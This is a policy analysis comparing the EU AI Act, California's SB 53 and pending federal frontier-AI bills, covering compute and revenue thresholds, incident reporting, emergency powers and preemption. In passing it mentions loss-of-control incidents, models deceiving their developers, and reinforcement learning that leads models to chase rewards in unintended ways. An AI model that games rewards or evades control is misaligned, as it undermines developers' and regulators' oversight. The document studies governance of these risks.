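The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The proposal regulated AI by its intended use, banning a few uses and putting strict duties on *high-risk* ones, such as choosing job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, but EU lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct instead, but the final agreement the next month included binding duties.

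The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest of these duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU law is also much stronger in other ways.

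| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Testing | Whatever the framework promises | Mandatory evaluations, including adversarial testing |
| Official access | No special inspection power | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model |
| Power over releases | None | The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
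| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice. About a thousand people took part. The experts finished the code on July 10, 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

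OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and find another way to prove that it does, whereas a company that refused to sign the White House accord had no obligations under it.

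The code's safety chapter requires every signer to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI used the same four categories in the framework it published for California. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a European list has in effect become enforceable in California against a company that adopted it.

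Unlike SB 53, the code also says a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, even if nobody is injured. This fits the Hugging Face attack much better than California's definition. The code asks signers to manage risks throughout a model's life, but the Act generally excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of the models in the attack was unreleased, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the Act applied. The Commission also still had no power to fine OpenAI in July 2026.

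The Commission sent its first information requests in late August, less than four weeks after its powers began. These requests let officials demand specific documents by a deadline without accusing a company of wrongdoing, and the Commission can fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers. California's attorney general served his subpoena on OpenAI about a month later. The EU makes its requests under a law written for these models, which should leave companies less room to dispute what they must hand over.

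The Commission may be limited more by its staff than by its legal powers. Its AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but only some of them evaluate models, while the others work on subjects such as research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the Act. The Commission has offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing, and it can draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Britain's AI Security Institute has far less legal power, but it has more than 100 technical staff and may be better equipped to find a dangerous ability in a model.

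### Criticism of delay and cost

The EU's original proposal did not address general-purpose AI models, which soon mattered most, but lawmakers noticed and changed the bill. Parliament adopted its position on these models in June 2023, and the resulting duties applied about two years later. Passing an AI law quickly can also be harder than it looks. California's legislature passed SB 53 within nine months, but only after the governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and SB 53 is much weaker than the EU's law.

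The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European bodies writing the technical standards that companies needed fell behind. In July 2025, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on major parts of the Act. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for the high-risk duties. Lawmakers then postponed them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The duties on general-purpose models were not postponed.

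The delay was embarrassing, but enforcing such broad duties without technical standards could have been worse for small companies. It offers only a limited lesson for frontier AI, because the code of practice for general-purpose models was barely ready when the duties covering those models began.

Estimates of the Act's cost have also caused disputes. In 2021, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that Mueller had misused their figures. Their estimate of about 17% in extra costs applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small part of the market, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

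Both sides were forecasting the cost of the high-risk duties, so neither estimate is much use for frontier models. Only a few companies train models above the threshold, and most of them already test for dangerous abilities. For these companies, a delayed release may cost more than the paperwork. The Act could still discourage a new European developer from training a model above the threshold, although Mistral, which had asked for the pause, signed the code.

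### Evidence from the first year

Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, because the law is meant to produce information that helps legislators write better policies later. By that measure, its first year was useful partly because of its failures. The July incident exposed a flaw in the reporting threshold within seven months, and OpenAI itself proposed a fix.

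It is much harder to tell whether SB 53 has changed what developers do. Most of the largest companies had safety frameworks before it passed, and they now also have to comply with EU law, so researchers can't easily attribute any improvement to either law. A year without a catastrophe would prove little, because catastrophes should be rare even if safety practices are poor.

Some of the evidence is also secret. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. Under the state's reading of the law, the Hugging Face attack would not have to be included.

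## Statutes that leave detail to be updated, and the bills before Congress

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the bill's definitions by regulation. Legislators removed this power and instead told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Legislators can ignore the recommendations, and any change still requires a new law. Other statutes let officials revise the details while the main duty stays in force, and the bills before Congress borrow several of their methods.

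### How a binding law can stay current

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator supplies the detail in codes of practice, which it can revise with a minister's consent and without a vote in Parliament. If prosecutors show that an employer ignored a relevant code, the employer has to prove that it met the duty some other way. Deaths of employees at work fell by about 85% over the next four decades, although the decline of mining and heavy industry explains part of the fall.

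Frontier developers know more than their regulators, so official guidance under a general duty could just describe what the largest companies already do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI carries a similar risk of capture, because the experts who drafted it relied partly on meetings with the developers it would cover.

A legislature can also let an agency change whom or what a statute covers. In 1984, Congress gave the US attorney general power to ban new drugs temporarily, because underground chemists could alter a banned molecule faster than officials could ban the new version. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025. The ban covered new variants as chemists made them, but it also covered substances that nobody had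 tested, and scientists complained that it made research on possible medicines harder.

The US Constitution limits such powers, though not severely so far. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court upheld the temporary drug power in *Touby v. United States* (1991) and kept the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A power to redefine "frontier model" would probably survive if the statute tied it to specific dangers. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power to change the Act's compute threshold. The European Parliament or the Council can block a change, and the EU treaties don't let the Commission alter the essential elements of a law this way.

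SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then meet California's reporting duty by following the designated document, but if it chooses this option and fails to follow the document, it breaks California law. Non-binding federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California. So far there has been little for the office to designate, since Congress has passed no reporting law for frontier AI. Using the provision would also make the state dependent on federal officials. If they weakened their guidance, California would have to notice and withdraw the designation.

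Expiry dates make a legislature return to a law, as Gersen wanted, but the debate may be about something else. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and that November Congress revived it for less than three months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that objections to the government's cybersecurity agency were helping to delay a long-term renewal. A review clause avoids this kind of lapse but may produce only a report.

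Emergency powers let officials act before they have full evidence, if they are willing to. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft immediately. On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China and the EU grounded the model within two days, while the FAA said it saw no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded it on March 13. Stopping a product has large and visible costs, so an official who isn't sure of the danger has a strong reason to wait.

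### Choosing which developers to cover

Most frontier AI laws start by using training compute to decide which models they cover. Developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training, and officials can check the figure without testing the model. But Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when California's SB 53 came into force would take a tenth as many about 27 months later, putting a new model with that ability far below the state's threshold. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count.

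The AI Act deals with this partly by treating its threshold as a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. This process is more accurate than a fixed number, but each decision requires expert staff and is open to dispute.

Revenue thresholds protect universities and small companies from duties they could hardly afford, but they are a poor guide to danger because a company can build a powerful model before it has any customers. By the spring of 2025, Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. SB 53's framework duty would not apply to such a company, however much compute it used, until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

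Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggest covering companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They argue that many of the dangers come from how a developer operates as a whole, including how it protects its research and uses unreleased models. Bank supervisors look at the whole bank for much the same reason. A spending test would also cover a large company that gets dangerous abilities from a smaller training run. It would miss a small company that imitates a leading model without spending much, for example by training on that model's answers.

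Measured capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but developers often can't predict it before training, as Schuett and colleagues pointed out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". The Trump administration's voluntary framework already uses classified cyber tests to decide which models it covers. Secret tests may suit a voluntary scheme for a few companies, but they would be a harsh basis for penalties.

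These tests miss different companies, so combining them can help if a statute covers any company that meets at least one. If a company must meet all of them, it escapes coverage whenever a single test misses it. SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, which keeps the law's burden small but lets a developer escape those duties by falling short on either measure.

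### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI suggested a different measure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

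To calculate perplexity, testers show a model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each word before that word appeared. (Models actually predict *tokens*, which are often parts of words.) For a passage of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)**

Suppose a model gave the words of a three-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

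The measure has advantages for a lawmaker because it produces a single number, takes little compute to calculate, and does not depend on testers finding the right prompt to draw out a hidden ability. Developers can also forecast it before a large training run, because models' predictions improve fairly regularly as developers add compute and data. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a well-known 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, who is now at Anthropic, showed this.

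Kaplan was nevertheless skeptical of the proposal. On December 4, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

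The last objection is the most serious for a statute. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous. Researchers also worry that this kind of training teaches models to chase rewards in unintended ways. A rule that made companies prefer reinforcement learning could therefore increase the risk it was supposed to control.

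Testers would also have to agree on a passage and keep it secret. Otherwise, a developer that had trained on the passage would get a misleadingly good score, and one that wanted to stay below a limit could train its model to predict that kind of text badly. Perplexity might still be useful as an early warning, alongside compute and spending. But if it were the only test of who is covered, it would have the same main fault as a compute threshold, because companies would improve their models in ways the test didn't measure.

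### Four federal proposals

Congress had not passed a general safety law for frontier AI by early December 2026, despite many drafts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Four proposals deal most directly with frontier developers.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act (outline) | Senate talks |
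|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety frameworks, transparency, incident reports | The same, plus annual audits and, for the largest developers, licensed outside verifiers | Safety frameworks, transparency, incident reports, outside checks | A duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Enforcement | Penalties of up to $1 million a day; state attorneys general keep a role | Up to $1 million per violation per day; the US attorney general and states that opt in; emergency orders | Civil penalties and emergency authority | Power to block releases, subject to challenge in court |
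| Updating | Preemption expires after three years | An under secretary writes and revises regulations, but can only raise the coverage thresholds | Sponsors promise a law that adapts | Extent of the government's power under negotiation |
| State laws | Displaces laws on model development | Displaces laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Leaves states free to go further | Would override state AI laws |
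| Status | Discussion draft; its sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act | In House committees since July 23; revised summary published November 19 | Outline published November 19; text to follow | No text published by mid-September |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first of these on June 4. The 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covered far more than safety, including fraud, research and the workforce. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes it as partly an effort to put existing federal programs into law. Its frontier provisions closely followed the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and it used the same $500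 million revenue threshold as SB 53. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it.

Seven weeks later, the same sponsors introduced a shorter bill limited to catastrophic risk, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sorts developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations into three tiers:

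- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A *large* developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, have outsiders audit its compliance every year, and register with the Commerce Department.
- A *very large* developer has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years. It must also hire a licensed verifier, which judges whether its safeguards are good enough and reports at least every six months.

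The spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, but a company also has to meet the revenue test, so a developer with no product could spend $20 billion and still face only the duties in the lowest tier.

The bill fixes the clearest flaw in SB 53 by defining a critical safety incident to include any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is injured and the model does not deceive its developer. The July attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly count.

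The bill also goes beyond making companies keep their own promises, because it requires a licensed verifier to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very open-ended, and a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use it to justify a lot of risk. Developers hire the verifiers, which are private organizations, so a lenient verifier may find it easier to get work. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke the license of any verifier whose methods have become obsolete. The revocation requirement is a clever way to keep testing current without writing any test into the law.

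A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls this "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". It is narrow partly because the under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. Raising them makes sense if the concern is that ordinary models will soon use 10²⁶ operations, but if better methods make smaller models dangerous, the thresholds will need to be lowered, which only Congress could do. The under secretary also could not change the definition of an incident.

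An agency also needs staff before it can update anything. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the only basis for the office responsible for this work is a single line in the bill's definitions. The bill provides no general funding for the office and authorizes fees meant to cover only the cost of registration. The OSHA and European examples suggest that such an office would miss its 180-day deadlines.

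The emergency power is the bill's strongest provision. After making a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with a new finding. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully risks ten years in prison.

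In exchange, this procedure would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat June's export-control directive to Anthropic with such a risk as their main reason, officials would have to make written findings, tell Congress within three days and eventually defend a final order in court. They might still give another reason, such as ordinary military secrecy, and use the older powers.

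LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on July 23 and had no further action by early September. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of an updated version on November 19 and said the full text would follow.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, appeared the same day. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the wording.

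*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a broader bill the following week. According to a Reuters account summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed over who would run the safety tests.

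Like other open-ended standards, a duty of care would need less updating than the House proposals, but a regulator with too few experts would find it harder to enforce. A power to block releases would fill the largest gap in existing law. Its value would depend on whether officials had evidence beyond the developer's own test results, which the negotiators had not settled. With only those results, an official will rarely be able to show that a model is unsafe.

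This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Should federal law displace state law?

The fight over preemption has lasted longer than any of these bills. In May 2025, the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them, and called for a bill to set one national policy. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, but it can lead to lawsuits and make states hesitate to pass new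 laws.

The case for a single national law is strongest for frontier models. A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build a safer version just for Illinois. If states impose different duties, the strictest large state in effect decides for everyone, including people who can't vote there. The federal government also has the classified information and national security staff that may be needed to judge these risks. Representative Scott Peters, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, praised the FRONTIER Act for uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states disagree on key definitions and on the scope of their laws.

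So far, though, the patchwork for frontier developers consists of three very similar laws. Opponents of preemption argue that the greater danger is a weak federal statute that stops states from doing better. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Congress to let states add to whatever it requires. Federal law has displaced a stricter state law before. In 2003, Congress passed a law that let companies send junk email until the recipient objected. It overrode a California law, due to take effect the following January, that would have required permission first.

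Some critics would accept preemption if they got more in return. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but concluded that its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It had no comparable provisions to replace some of those laws.

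The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law more narrowly. It would displace state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but leave states free to regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue. For the largest developers, the federal duties would be stronger than SB 53's in most respects, since they add audits, faster incident reports and emergency orders. One exception is whistleblower protection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that the June draft had a strong section on this and the FRONTIER Act has none.

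But the bill's preemption, unlike the June draft's, has no expiry date. It also covers more companies than the bill's duties do, because it protects every AI developer from state rules in these areas, including companies below the federal thresholds. For example, a state could not require a safety framework from a well-funded developer with no revenue, even though federal law would not require one either.

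Under the July text, SB 53 could also lose much of its force before anything replaced it. The text does not delay preemption, but it would give developers up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and the government up to six months to set up incident reporting. Congress could easily prevent this gap by making each part of the preemption take effect on the same day as the matching federal duty.

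Congress could also limit the number of standards without requiring a single one. Under the Clean Air Act, California can set stricter rules for new cars than the federal government if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. Other states can copy California's rules but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. The arrangement has lasted for more than half a century, but it depends on federal consent. In June 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked three of California's waivers, and the state sued the same day.
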